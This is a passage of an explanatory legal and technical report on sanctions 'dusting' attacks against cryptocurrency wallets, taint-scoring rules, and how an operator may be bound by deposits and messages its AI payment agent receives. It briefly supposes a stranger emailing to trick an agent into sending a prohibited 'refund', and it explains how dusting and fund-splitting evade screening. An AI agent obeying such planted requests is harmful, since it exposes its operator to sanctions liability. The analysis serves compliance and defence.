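OFAC then lifted the sanctions without conceding that it had lacked the power to impose them. In its notice, it acknowledged "novel legal and policy issues", though it presented the decision as discretionary, as Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025) points out. But the Texas trial court declared the sanctions unlawful and, according to Blockworks' *Appeals court grants motion to dismiss in Tornado Cash suit*, barred the government from enforcing them.

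That left the Eleventh Circuit with nothing to decide in the Florida appeal. The government and the plaintiffs disagreed about when the case had become moot, but they jointly asked the court to end it. CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal* reports that the court vacated Wetherell's ruling, so it no longer has legal force, and told the trial court to dismiss the case.

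Neither case settled whether a person is liable for receiving sanctioned funds they did not ask for. The Florida ruling no longer counts, and the Fifth Circuit decided a different question, so OFAC's general rules still apply.

### The Kraken dusting of 2026

Many of the 2022 recipients held their own keys, but the targets in August 2026 were customers of Kraken, an American exchange that holds cryptocurrency for them and screens incoming funds.

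*12,000 Tiny Transfers Put Kraken's Compliance Controls to the Test* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that roughly 12,000 transfers, each worth between a few cents and a few dollars, reached addresses linked to Kraken between 17 and 24 August. The count comes from the analytics firm Arkham Intelligence. Kraken's automated screening connected the money to wallets under UK and EU sanctions and locked the customers' accounts. By 26 August, the transfers were continuing, and Kraken had restored access but was still holding the transferred funds and working with the authorities.

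Accounts from this wave can't have been locked for much more than nine days, and many were probably locked for less. Kraken did not disclose how many customers it had locked out or how much money it was holding. The number of customers could be well below 12,000, because one customer can receive several transfers.

Kraken believed the attack was meant to cause the lockouts. A spokesperson said the attackers probably expected sanctioned funds to trigger "a full account lock". Kraken also thought the attackers wanted to spread sanctioned money across other platforms and undermine trust in cryptocurrency, according to Unlock-bc, a news site. Nobody had broken into Kraken's systems, and there were no reports of stolen customer assets.

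Kraken eventually treated the account and the dust separately, which shows that a large exchange can restore a customer's access without releasing the suspicious money. OFAC's FAQ 646 allows US holders to isolate blocked currency in a similar way. Customers would have avoided a good deal of trouble if Kraken's software had isolated the dust from the start.

An earlier and smaller set of transfers may have done more damage for its size. Unlock-bc reports that a wallet associated with HTX sent 166 small payments in the stablecoin USDT, and that 15 of the receiving addresses were related to Kraken. About $4.2 million in associated funds were frozen during compliance reviews. Even at $5 each, the 166 payments would have cost only $830, so if they caused all the freezes, the sender tied up about $5,000 for every dollar spent.

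### Who sent the money to Kraken's customers?

On 20 August, HTX denied responsibility for the unsolicited transfers, which were already causing trouble for users of other exchanges. It said an internal review had found no official activity behind them. According to Chepkova, HTX suggested that independent actors might have sent some of the dust amid disputes over frozen funds. It was also investigating whether analysts had mistakenly attributed the wallet to it.

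The link to HTX rests partly on an address that the exchange once published in its proof of reserves, a disclosure meant to show that an exchange holds its customers' money. This is reasonable evidence that the wallet belonged to HTX at some point, but as Unlock-bc notes, it doesn't show who controlled the wallet in August 2026.

Exchanges commonly pay customers' withdrawals from a shared "hot wallet", which they keep connected to the internet, so a customer who requests many small withdrawals to other people's addresses can make the exchange appear to be the sender. Whether this happened at HTX is speculation, but it would be consistent with both the public ledger and HTX's denial. At the end of August, Kraken still did not know who was behind the transfers.

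If a customer can do this, an attacker would need only an account at a government-sanctioned exchange to dust wallets with sanctioned funds, not a sanctioned wallet's key or stolen money. Tornado Cash offered a similar opportunity in 2022, when ordinary ether sent through the sanctioned service became a problem for its recipient.

The Kraken campaign was also cheap. Before network fees, its 12,000 transfers would have cost $1,200 at an average of 10 cents each, or $24,000 at $2 each. Even the higher figure is about a fifth of the likely cost of the 2022 campaign, and the Kraken campaign made about 20 times as many transfers.

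### What UK and EU sanctions require of a recipient

Kraken described the dust as subject to UK and EU sanctions, and accounts of the incident do not mention the SDN List. If OFAC had not blocked the sender, a recipient's duties came from UK or EU law, where that law applied to them. Those duties can differ from American ones, as the UK and EU sanctions programmes on Russia show.

The UK's regulations prohibit anyone from dealing with funds that a listed person owns, holds or controls. The standing duty to report applies only to certain kinds of business, which have included cryptocurrency exchanges and custodial wallet providers since August 2022. These businesses must tell the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation as soon as practicable if, in the course of business, they learn or have reasonable cause to suspect that they are dealing with a listed person.

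A London market-research firm that received dust in its own wallet would therefore probably not have to report it unprompted, unlike an American firm. But its agent still couldn't spend the money. Since June 2022, the UK has been able to impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge or suspicion, so the firm would take a similar risk to an American one if it let the agent treat the deposit as ordinary income.

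The asset freeze in the EU's Russia regulation comes with a broader duty to report. Individuals and companies of every kind must give their national authority any information they have about frozen funds within two weeks of acquiring it. The regulation is more lenient about mistakes, since people are not liable if they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that their actions would breach it. This defense could protect an operator whose agent spent a few cents before anyone had reason to suspect where the money came from, but it would be much harder to rely on after screening software had flagged the deposit.

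The EU can also ban transactions with a cryptocurrency service without freezing its assets. Money from such a service isn't necessarily frozen property, so there may be nothing to report, but sending it back could be a prohibited transaction. The American rules on rejected transactions have much the same gap. A dusted exchange customer's obligations therefore depend on the type of sanction behind the alert as well as on who sent the money.

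Kraken's customers had few of these decisions to make because the exchange held the keys, did the screening and kept the dust. Customers could not use their accounts until the exchange had finished.

### Strangers' tokens and AI wallets

The accounts of the two campaigns don't identify any AI agent as a target or recipient of sanctioned dust, so what follows about agents is inference.

Strangers have, however, sent other kinds of tokens to a wallet associated with an AI. In 2024, Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, was running Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on X. That October, an unknown person created a joke cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT), inspired by the bot's favourite subject. The bot promoted it, and people sent GOAT and other tokens to the bot's wallet. The holdings grew to more than $1 million in value as the price of GOAT rose.

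The senders had an obvious motive, because a mention from the bot could raise a token's price. The case shows that strangers will readily send assets to an AI's wallet once they know the address, although none of this was sanctions dusting, and Truth Terminal was not a fully independent agent, since Ayrey controlled the wallet. An operator could easily miss one deposit from a sanctioned address among hundreds of joke tokens, and treating every unexpected deposit as an emergency would create a lot of work.

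The events of 2022 would have affected an agent somewhat differently from Sun and Sassano. Aave blocked dusted wallets only on its website, so an agent that called Aave's programs directly could have carried on as usual. An agent that depended on a screened website or payment service would have received a refusal. Unless its developer had planned for this, the agent might have kept retrying or abandoned its task, and the operator might have learned of the problem only from the missing results.

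A small firm whose purchasing agent is mistakenly blocked could also wait longer to have the block removed. Sun and Sassano complained publicly to large audiences, and Aave responded to the outcry within days. The firm would have to go through customer support.

The Kraken case is the closer precedent for an agent that pays from an exchange account. Automated screening can lock an account whether a person or a program is using it, and a lock of even a few days could ruin a time-sensitive task. The operator would have to wait, as Kraken's customers did, for the exchange to separate the dust from everything else.

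Ling and colleagues found 811 addresses in Coinbase's x402 catalogue belonging to sellers of services to agents. If an attacker could get sanctioned funds onto Base, dusting all of these addresses with one cent each would cost about $10, including gas.

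## How does a small transfer contaminate a whole wallet?

A small transfer contaminates a whole wallet only if the software that screens the wallet uses a rule that treats it that way. The blockchain does not mark any ether as dirty, so the software infers taint from the record of transfers, and the exchange or website using the software decides how to respond. A wallet that an attacker can taint for a few cents under one rule may cost more than a thousand dollars to taint under another.

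### Four ways to count the same 0.1 ether

The main rules are:

- **Any contact taints everything.** A wallet that receives any amount from a sanctioned or tainted address becomes wholly tainted itself.
- **Proportional taint.** Tainted money mixes evenly with the rest, so every payment out of the wallet carries the same share of it.
- **First in, first out.** Money leaves the wallet in the order it arrived, so tainted ether stays put until the owner has spent everything that came before it.
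- **Minimum threshold.** The software measures taint but ignores it below a set level, here 5 percent of the balance.

Suppose a firm's wallet holds 10 clean ether and receives 0.1 ether from a sanctioned address. The tainted part is 0.1 out of 10.1 ether, or 0.99 percent. The firm's agent then pays 1 ether to a data seller whose wallet already holds 9 clean ether.

| Rule | Firm's wallet (9.1 ether left) | Seller's wallet (now 10 ether) |
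|---|---|---|
| Any contact | All 9.1 ether tainted | All 10 ether tainted |
| Proportional | 0.0901 ether tainted (0.99%) | 0.0099 ether tainted (0.099%) |
| First in, first out | 0.1 ether tainted (1.1%) | Clean |
| 5% threshold | 0.99%, treated as clean | 0.099%, treated as clean |

Under the any-contact rule, a single payment turns 0.1 ether of sanctioned money into 19.1 ether of tainted money. The proportional and first-in, first-out rules keep the total at 0.1 ether and differ only in where they assign it. If the firm tops up the wallet and keeps paying 1 ether at a time, then under first in, first out the first ten payments will be clean and the eleventh will contain all of the tainted ether, making that payment 10 percent tainted.

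The any-contact rule is the cheapest to exploit, because the smallest possible transfer taints a wallet of any size. With a 5 percent threshold, the attacker would have to send about a nineteenth of what the target holds. For this firm, that is about 0.53 ether, or $1,316 at the price of $2,500 per ether assumed earlier. The threshold protects a large balance much better than a small one, so an operator who sensibly keeps an agent's balance small also lets an attacker push the wallet over the threshold cheaply.

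### How taint reaches third parties

Under the any-contact rule, the seller's wallet taints everyone the seller pays, then everyone they pay, and so on down the chain. Screening systems can limit this by counting hops (transfers from one address to the next) and ignoring anything too many hops from the sanctioned source. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI) has given three to five hops as the range for indirect risk, according to TRM Labs' *UK Designates HTX*.

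Even with a five-hop limit, a single transfer to one victim reaches 11,110 other wallets if every wallet pays ten new ones. A hop limit also doesn't protect the victim, who is one hop from the attacker.

An agent could spread taint faster than a person because it may pay many sellers in a day without anyone checking its balance. If those sellers used any-contact screening, they might start refusing the agent's payments, and the operator would lose suppliers as well as an account. No such case is on record.

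Second-hand taint mostly does not keep a wallet's transactions off the blockchain. Block producers, the companies and individuals who assemble transactions into blocks, can leave out any transaction. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) identifies three large producers on Ethereum that followed the sanctions on the mixer Tornado Cash. The strictest of them produced 10.81 percent of the blocks in the study and never included a direct interaction with the mixer's ether pools. But it also produced 11.1 percent of the blocks that contained transactions from heavily tainted senders, so it evidently was not filtering them. A dusted wallet can therefore keep making transfers, and its problems arise at the exchanges, websites and payment services that screen it.

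### What the Tornado Cash record shows

Liu and colleagues traced ether from Tornado Cash throughout the US sanctions, from August 2022 to March 2025. The data covered 957 days, 6.79 million blocks and 1.07 billion transactions.

By the end, about 67.9 million addresses held ether that could have come from the mixer. Their combined balance was about 128 million ether, comparable to the entire supply. A rule that flags any link to the mixer, however many transfers back, would flag all of these addresses and be useless as a warning. More than 99 percent of them were less than 5 percent tainted, so a 5 percent threshold would leave only 622,781 to review.

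The study also found that in the first 48 hours after the sanctions, dusting with 12 ether from the mixer's smallest pool tainted addresses holding at least 9 million ether, more than 750,000 times as much. The targets included the Ethereum Foundation and several large exchanges, Kraken among them.

The high ratio of tainted ether to ether sent depends heavily on the choice of targets. Twelve ether makes 120 withdrawals of 0.1 ether, so the average withdrawal tainted about 75,000 ether, and a few huge exchange wallets must account for most of the total. The 9 million ether is the amount a yes-or-no rule would have flagged, and nobody actually froze it. Under a 5 percent threshold, tainting the same balances would have taken about 475,000 ether.

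Liu and colleagues argue that any yes-or-no classification must eventually fail in this way. To be useful, it has to let taint pass from sanctioned addresses to the people who deal with them. But then anyone who holds tainted money can taint any address they choose, and the tainted share of all addresses can grow towards 100 percent. A service that relies on the classification must either turn away a growing number of innocent users or ignore it. Their example is Aave's website, which rejected dusted wallets in 2022.

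A service could avoid the problem by flagging only the addresses on the sanctions list. Dusting would then achieve nothing, but a sanctioned party could easily evade the flag by moving its money to a new address. The study's figures suggest that this is common. Excluding Tornado Cash, the Ethereum addresses that OFAC had sanctioned held roughly 279,000 ether when they were listed and about 1,300 in March 2025.

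### Scoring taint by degree

In place of a yes-or-no label, Liu and colleagues give each address an "impurity score", which is a version of the proportional rule:

1. On the day the sanctions begin, the whole balance of every sanctioned address counts as tainted, and every other address starts at zero.
2. When an address sends ether, the tainted amount that moves is the amount sent multiplied by the sender's tainted share.
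3. The recipient's tainted amount rises by that much, unless the recipient is itself sanctioned, in which case its whole balance counts.
4. The score is the address's tainted ether divided by its total ether.

The method rounds the tainted amount up to the smallest unit of ether, so any payment from a slightly tainted address passes on at least one unit of taint. This partly explains why the study found that many addresses had some taint but few had much.

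The score counts only ether and ignores other tokens, which is a problem for many agents. The research firm's agent keeps its spending money in USDC and holds only 0.05 ether for network fees. A stranger could push the wallet's score past 5 percent with less than $7 of tainted ether, however much USDC it held. A transfer of 0.1 ether, as in 2022, would raise the score to 67 percent. A commercial screening product may combine different tokens, so an operator has reason to ask whether theirs does.

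### The test on the Bybit theft

In a preprint of the same title, Liu, Ryan and colleagues (2025) tested the score on the theft from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, but the published version omits this test. The Bybit theft was then the largest on record. According to Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), the October 2026 hack of Binance is now the largest.

The researchers started from the theft and let the method flag every address it could trace with a score of at least 5 percent. They compared the result with a public list of addresses linked to the thieves, compiled by the analytics firm Elliptic. Two measures summarise the outcome:

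- Precision is the share of flagged addresses that belong on the list. The method flagged 9,266 addresses, of which 9,045 were on it, so precision was 97.61 percent.
- Recall is the share of listed addresses that the method flagged. It found 9,045 of 12,210 and missed 3,165, so recall was 74.08 percent.

Low precision hurts innocent people, who get flagged by mistake. Low recall helps thieves.

Liu and colleagues checked the 221 flagged addresses that were not on the list by hand and concluded that 103 had taken part in the theft. The other 118 belonged to general services the thieves had used, such as exchanges. The researchers count these as correct too and put the adjusted precision at 100 percent. That is too generous here, because a service that received stolen money from a customer is much like the innocent third party that a good rule should spare. If only 103 of the 221 are counted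 as correct, the adjusted precision is 98.7 percent.

Lowering the threshold to 2.6 percent or less reduced precision from about 97 percent to 67 percent or less, while recall stayed at around 75 percent. The lower thresholds produced many more apparent false alarms and caught hardly any more of the listed addresses. Some of the apparent false alarms were thieves' addresses missing from the list, so the real drop in precision was smaller. The dusted wallet in the worked example, at 0.99 percent, falls in this unreliable range.

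These results are encouraging for tracing thieves, but they do not measure how well the score protects people from dust, because the list contained no group of dusted wallets for the method to clear. The reason to expect protection is arithmetic, since a small amount divided by a large balance is close to zero. Liu and colleagues also warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of crime, and they describe 5 percent as an experimental baseline, not a recommendation.

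### Would a threshold help real evaders?

If a threshold is public, sanctioned parties could split their money into pieces too small to trigger an alert. How well this works depends on what the threshold measures.

People can get around a threshold set as a fixed amount by splitting their deposits. If an exchange ignores tainted deposits below 1 ether, someone with 100 sanctioned ether can make 102 deposits of slightly less than 1 ether each. Splitting doesn't get around a percentage threshold, because a small piece of sanctioned money in a new wallet is still 100 percent tainted. To get below a 5 percent threshold, the owner of 100 tainted ether would have to mix it with more than 1,900 clean ether.

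Evaders can sometimes find that much clean ether, for instance by borrowing it briefly or passing their money through a large shared pool. Liu and colleagues concede that their method is vulnerable to this, and it is one reason the Bybit test missed a quarter of the listed addresses. Dilution also happens when no one is trying to evade detection. When the sanctions ended, addresses that were less than 5 percent tainted held 76 percent of the ether traced to Tornado Cash. Much of it was in the shared wallets of exchanges and other services, where flagging it would have affected every customer.

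Screeners can counter splitting in several ways, such as adding up deposits from the same source instead of judging each one alone. This doesn't make dusting cheap again, because an attacker would still have to send more than 5 percent of the victim's balance.

Splitting money also leaves traces. Liu and colleagues found that both the Bybit thief and people withdrawing from Tornado Cash tended to split money across many addresses, pass it through intermediaries and merge it again, which an ordinary customer has little reason to do.

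Ignoring small deposits may even deprive evaders of information. Among people who moved Tornado Cash money to Binance in several deposits, 39 percent sent a small test deposit before larger sums. One person sent KuCoin, another exchange, about 0.1 ether and then four deposits of 10 to 12 ether. If an exchange lets every small deposit through, evaders can't use a small test to predict what will happen to a large deposit.

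TRM Labs, which sells screening software, recommends looking at both the number of hops between a wallet and a sanctioned party and how often money has travelled between them. It considers a wallet with three or four indirect paths to HTX very different from one with hundreds. Checking frequency would catch evaders who add just enough hops to get past a fixed limit. But a duster could exploit a simple count of paths by sending hundreds of tiny transfers to one wallet. The count would need to weigh value and direction, since the transfers a wallet's owner makes are better evidence about the owner than the transfers strangers make.

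The objection is therefore a good reason not to rely only on a fixed money threshold. It is much weaker against a percentage threshold combined with running totals and a check for unusual patterns. Liu and colleagues recommend something close to this combination.

### When the sanctioned party is a whole exchange

All of these rules assume that the starting list of sanctioned addresses is informative. That assumption became harder to make on 26 May 2026, when the UK sanctioned Huobi Global SA, the Panamanian company that operates HTX. Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Firm HTX Accused by UK of Helping Russia Move Money* (2026) reports that the government alleged HTX had helped move $1.5 billion back to the Kremlin. Three days after the sanctions, OFSI published an FAQ clarifying that it considers the exchange itself covered, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

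HTX is one of the world's five largest cryptocurrency exchanges, so listing all of it makes taint scores less informative. A link to a hacking group's wallet is strong evidence of something wrong, whereas a link to HTX may only mean that someone once traded with one of its many ordinary customers. If, hypothetically, one HTX customer in a thousand were moving money for Russia, an alert that treated all customers alike would usually flag the wrong person. Outer Temple Chambers, a set of barristers in London, warns that people who never dealt with HTX may have their assets frozen because they received money that had earlier passed through the exchange.

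Listing only the suspicious addresses would have problems too. Experts quoted by Woodman (2026) in *Europe sanctioned crypto exchange HTX* say HTX has been rapidly generating new accounts in a way that can confuse authorities and compliance staff. The list would therefore soon be out of date, and outsiders can't easily tell whose money an exchange is sending from a shared wallet.

The UK can reasonably prohibit all dealings with HTX, but screeners need not treat every link to it as equally alarming. TRM Labs advises firms reviewing past dealings with HTX to separate customers with small, infrequent transactions from those with large flows that resemble sanctions evasion. In its data, settlements linked to A7, the Russian payment network at the centre of the UK's case, ran from $2 million to $40 million each. The transfers that led Kraken to lock customers' accounts in August were worth a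 few dollars at most, so a system that gave any weight to size could have distinguished them from those settlements.

### A taint score is not the legal test

A taint score estimates risk. The US legal test is whether a sanctioned party has an interest in the property, and the UK test is whether a listed person owns, holds or controls it. Neither test sets a minimum percentage of taint.

The firm with 10.1 ether could therefore pass a 5 percent screen and still have to freeze and report 0.1 ether, worth $250. If its software raises no alert below the threshold, the firm may not learn of this obligation until the deadline has passed. A threshold that works well for deciding whether to lock an account can therefore be too high for identifying funds that must be reported.

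The score can also be high when there is nothing to freeze. If a trader buys ether that belonged to a sanctioned person several owners ago and keeps it in a new wallet, that wallet could score 100 percent. Whether the sanctioned person still has an interest in the ether depends on the terms of the sales in between, which the blockchain does not record.

Technical remedies can also conflict with the law. Liu and colleagues suggest giving users a safe way to "burn", or destroy, tainted assets that they receive by accident. But a US person who destroyed blocked property without OFAC's permission would probably be dealing in it, which is prohibited.

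The data seller's position is less clear than the firm's. The seller received 0.0099 tainted ether, worth about $25, under the proportional rule and none under the first in, first out rule. The legal test does not refer to either method. The firm could have avoided this uncertainty for the seller by moving the 0.1 ether to a separate address before its agent paid anyone.

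## When does something an agent received bind its operator?

A message an agent receives can bind its operator before any person has seen it. Some legal duties begin on delivery, such as the duty to answer a request for personal data. Others begin only when the recipient knows the relevant facts, such as the duty not to help anyone breach a court order. It is harder to say when an operator knows those facts if it uses an agent, because the agent may have read and filed a message that nobody at the firm has opened.

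### Control, knowledge and benefit

Enzer and colleagues published their analysis in July 2026, before any enforcement action over an AI agent's payment. They expect US authorities to ask who controlled the transaction, who knew about the risk and who benefited, and to care little about whether the software was legally an "agent".

Control covers who funded the wallet, who set the agent's permissions, who controlled the signing step and who could have blocked the payment. Knowledge includes what people could have found out. If a firm had access to screening results or data on a wallet's risk and never looked, that counts against it. Benefit means economic gain from the transaction or from running the agent.

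These factors expose each participant differently:

| Participant | What increases its exposure |
|---|---|
| Operator ("deployer") | Funding the wallet, setting objectives or spending limits, profiting from the payment |
| Wallet provider | Holding keys or signing, running policy controls, failing to do screening that could have stopped the transfer |
| Stablecoin issuer | Being able to freeze, destroy or blacklist tokens |
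| Protocol (the underlying programs) | A founder or organisation that keeps control and could in practice avoid the transaction |

Enzer and colleagues treat the operator as the first candidate for liability. A protocol's developers face the least risk of liability if nobody can change or control the code, as with the Tornado Cash pools.

The analysis fits an agent that receives money less well than one that pays. Nobody at the hypothetical research firm could control whether the sanctioned cents arrived, and a few cents are hardly a benefit. But the firm controls what its agent does next, and it could have looked up the sender on the public ledger at any time. It therefore has a good argument about the deposit, but a much weaker one if the agent spends the money three weeks later. Because civil liability is strict, these points would mostly affect whom OFAC pursues and how hard.

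Criminal liability requires more, but deliberate ignorance can meet the requirement. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that Enzer and colleagues cite, the Supreme Court described wilful blindness as believing that a fact is highly probable and deliberately avoiding confirming it. An operator who has never heard of dusting doesn't meet that test, but one who switches off deposit alerts because they keep listing sanctioned addresses might.

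Enzer and colleagues also suggest allocating the risk by contract, for example through indemnities. An indemnity can move the cost to a wallet provider, but OFAC can still penalise the operator.

### Receiving something without knowing it

In traditional agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else. It isn't clear that software can agree to anything, so Enzer and colleagues suggest that a definition in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every US state except New York has adopted, fits better. UETA defines an "electronic agent" as, roughly, a program that starts actions or responds to electronic records without a person reviewing them. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind in 1999, but the definition fits the research firm's agent well.

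Under Delaware's version, reprinted in Justia's *2014 Delaware Code* (2014), two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing. The firm's agent can therefore commit the firm to buying a dataset that none of its employees has heard of.

The act is similarly strict about incoming records. A record counts as received when it enters, in a form the system can process, a system that the recipient uses for that type of record and can retrieve it from. The versions published by the Michigan and Massachusetts legislatures add that this holds even if no individual is aware of the receipt. The Maine Legislature's *Uniform Electronic Transaction Act* defines an information processing system broadly enough to include an agent's inbox. Hawaii's version, available from FindLaw, also requires that the record reach the intended recipient.

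An invoice sent to the research firm's invoice inbox is therefore received when it lands there. It is less clear whether a court paper sent to the same inbox counts as received, because the firm doesn't use that address for court papers. If the agent automatically replies "thanks, we have your message", it gives the sender proof of receipt. Under the act, an electronic acknowledgement establishes that a record was received, though not that its content arrived intact.

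UETA applies only between parties who have agreed to deal electronically, which a stranger and the firm usually haven't. Receiving an offer doesn't mean accepting it. UETA also doesn't determine when OFAC's reporting deadline starts.

Receipt is also different from knowledge. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the American Law Institute's influential summary of US case law, a principal is generally taken to know what its agent knows if the fact is material to the agent's duties. If a mailroom clerk opens a legal notice and forgets it, the company still has notice. The rule has an exception for agents who act against their principal's interests.

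The same Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it, not as an agent, so the rule doesn't directly cover AI agents. A court could, for example, treat a message that only the agent has read like an unopened letter and ask whether the firm had reason to know what was in it. Or it could ask what the system's programmers knew when they wrote the code, as Singapore's Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a case about trading programs that had exchanged cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate.

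The Singapore approach would strongly favor operators, because someone who set up an agent in January could not have known about a message that arrived in June. But the court considered deterministic programs, which always respond to the same input in the same way, and agents built on language models often don't.

US courts will probably treat an operator as knowing what its agent reads in a channel the operator assigned to it. Otherwise a company could avoid legal responsibility for knowing what its mail says by having software read it instead of a clerk. This is much less certain for material outside the agent's job, such as a remark about sanctions in the footer of a web page it visited to compare prices.

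If that is right, a more capable agent can leave its operator in a worse position than a simple one. Ordinary wallet software shows a deposit and a balance. A more capable agent might look up the sender, log that the address belongs to a sanctioned party, and then carry on buying data. That log is written evidence of what the firm could have known.

### How OFAC treats missing controls

Two settlements from 2025 show what happens when a company has the relevant information and no process for using it.

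ShapeShift ran an online cryptocurrency exchange from Denver. A customer sent in one asset, and the company's algorithms sent back another from its own inventory, up to 20,000 times a day. Between December 2016 and October 2018 it made 17,183 exchanges, worth about $12.6 million, with users in Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria. According to OFAC (2025), it had no sanctions compliance programme until it received a subpoena. But it had some users' IP addresses, which indicate location, and OFAC held that this gave it "reason to know" where those users were.

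Exodus makes wallet software and never held its users' money or processed their exchanges. Its terms of use banned people in embargoed countries, but for much of the period it had no practical way to keep them out, and it hadn't adequately told its staff about the ban. OFAC (2025) counted 254 occasions when Exodus helped customers who had said they were in Iran. On 12 of them, support staff knew that partner exchanges blocked Iranians because of US law and still recommended software that hides a user's location.

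OFAC's *Settlement Agreement* (2026) with the brokerage TradeStation provides a comparison, because TradeStation reported itself:

| Company | Apparent violations | Reported itself? | Egregious? | Settlement | Per violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShapeShift | 17,183 | No | No | $750,000 | $44 |
| TradeStation | 481 | Yes | No | $1,110,661 | $2,309 |
| Exodus | 254 | No | 12 of them | $3,103,360 | $12,218 |

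The figure for ShapeShift is misleadingly low. OFAC accepted less than 2 percent of the $39.5 million base penalty, largely because the company had closed and had little money. In the Exodus case, the 12 egregious violations produced about 95 percent of the base penalty, while the other 242 added $1,000 each. A mistake by an operator's agent is much closer to the $1,000 violations, as long as nobody at the firm knew about it and let it continue.

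ShapeShift is the closest match to an unattended agent, since software did the trading and apparently nobody checked the counterparties. An operator who receives cryptocurrency has even better information than ShapeShift did, because the ledger shows the sending address of every deposit. Exodus shows the risk of relying on written instructions, because OFAC cited the company's terms of use as evidence that it knew about the prohibition. An operator who instructs an agent not to deal with sanctioned parties, but gives it no way to screen them, would be in a similar position.

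Wallet providers can also be liable when their users hold the keys, as Exodus was. OFAC advises companies working with new technology to consider sanctions compliance during development and beta testing.

Still, both companies chose to serve those customers and earned transaction fees. Neither case involved an unsolicited deposit from a stranger, and OFAC has less reason to punish a recipient who did nothing to invite one.

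### Does the sender break the law too?

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act makes it unlawful to cause a violation as well as to commit one. OFAC relied partly on a rule of this kind for Exodus's 12 egregious violations, and DLA Piper's *OFAC sanctions enforcement in fintech and crypto* (2026) warns that one US company may be liable for causing another's violation.

The rule also applies to foreigners. In 2017, CSE Global and its subsidiary CSE TransTel, both of Singapore, agreed to pay about $12 million. TransTel had made dollar payments connected with Iranian contracts through a Singapore bank, which caused banks unaware of the Iranian link to breach US sanctions. The stranger who emails the research firm is trying to do roughly the same thing, since the stranger will have caused a prohibited payment if the agent sends the "refund".

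Dusting alone is a harder case. If the recipient freezes the money and reports it on time, the sender may not have caused any violation, although an American sender would have broken the law by dealing in blocked property. If the recipient misses the deadline because nobody noticed the deposit, the sender arguably caused that violation.

None of this clears the recipient, because two people can be liable for the same payment. But evidence of a deliberate attack should help the firm when OFAC decides how to respond, so the firm would be wise to attach the stranger's email to its report.

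### Other duties a stranger can start

Sanctions law is unusual in how little it asks about the recipient's state of mind, but a stranger can start other legal duties by sending something. They differ a good deal in how easily the recipient can get out of them:

| What arrives | What starts the duty | Deadline | Can the recipient refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court freezing order | Service or notice for the people it names, knowledge for others | At once, plus any dates in the order | No, but those affected can ask the court to change it |
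| Privileged papers sent to a US lawyer by mistake | The lawyer knows, or should know, of the mistake | "Promptly" | No, though the duty is only to tell the sender |
| EU request for personal data | Receipt | One month, or three for complex cases | Only if clearly unfounded or excessive |
| US copyright takedown notice | A valid notice reaches the service | "Expeditiously" | Yes, at the risk of a damages claim |
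| More than $10,000 in cash, in business | Receipt | 15 days | Yes for banknotes, but not for a blockchain transfer |
| Inside information | The recipient knows, or should know, what it is | None; the duty lasts until the news is public or out of date | No |

### Court orders delivered as dust

Hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, on 29 October 2026. The theft affected wallets on ten blockchains, according to Malinga (2026), in *Binance secures order to freeze stolen $6.5bn crypto*. The FBI blamed a North Korean group. On 18 November a court in the Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), a financial free zone, granted a worldwide order freezing up to $6.5 billion in assets. 方 (2026), in *幣安遭竊63億美元追查北韓駭客 首創發送比特幣微額交易送達法院禁令*, identifies the claimant as a Binance subsidiary, Nest Clearing and Custody Limited.

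The lawyers had nobody to hand the order to, so the court let them deliver it through the blockchain. On 1 December they sent bitcoin dust to addresses linked to the theft, with messages in English, Korean and Chinese that pointed to the court papers. Slashdot's *Binance Serves North Korean Hackers a Court Order* (2026) quotes CoinDesk's count of 23,444 addresses, each sent 18 to 33 cents. Delivery cost about $5,800 in total. About 94 percent of the addresses had been empty, so most of the notices probably went to wallets that nobody was watching.

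Courts in New York and London had already authorised something similar by 2022, according to CMS's *Interim freezing order against Persons Unknown*. They allowed delivery by NFT, a unique digital token sent to the defendant's wallet.

The notices, quoted by Lyon (2026) in *Binance uses crypto dust to freeze $6.5B in stolen bitcoin*, warned that disobedience "may be punishable as contempt of court". Bitcoin has no issuer to freeze it, so the order cannot stop it from moving and depends on people and companies obeying.

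Suppose the research firm also held some bitcoin, and a seller had once paid it a refund in coins that turned out to be stolen. Its address might then be on the list. A freezing order with placeholder names, issued by ADGM Courts (2022) and apparently a sample, gives an idea of what the firm would face:

- The order takes effect against a named party once that party is served or given notice of it.
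- Anyone else commits contempt only by knowingly helping or permitting a breach.
- The order mostly does not bind people outside the financial zone, unless they are subject to the court's jurisdiction or a local court enforces it.
- Anyone affected can apply at any time to change or cancel it, and the claimant must pay third parties' reasonable costs.

The two companies named in the sample also had three weeks to list their larger assets under oath. Under terms like these, an American bystander would have little immediate reason to fear contempt. It would be worse off if the order defined the defendants broadly enough to include whoever controls a listed address. According to HSF Kramer's *ADGM courts decide they have jurisdiction to issue worldwide freezing orders*, the court's power to make such an order does not depend on serving the defendant in the zone.

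Someone who has never heard of the order isn't knowingly helping to breach it, so 方 goes a little too far in reporting that the listing means exchanges can no longer plead ignorance when they accept the stolen coins. But a large exchange will find it hard to prove ignorance. Lyon reports that Gibson Dunn, Binance's law firm, plans to keep updating a list of about 26,000 addresses so that businesses can freeze the assets quickly. An innocent person whose address is on that list is likely to have trouble with an exchange well before a judge considers their case.

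Using an agent complicates the question of whether the operator knew about the court's order. Many wallet programs don't display messages attached to transfers, so their users would never see the notice. But an agent that reads every message might well have read it, followed the link and summarised the order in its log. If a court treated the operator as having read what the agent read, any later transfer of the coins would look like a knowing breach.

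The notice may also be worthless. Lyon describes a reported 2025 dusting campaign in which a firm using the name Salomon Brothers tried to repossess 2.3 million dormant bitcoin. Anyone can send a few cents with legal language and a link attached, so the recipient has to confirm the order with the court without relying on the link.

### Misdirected papers and requests for personal data

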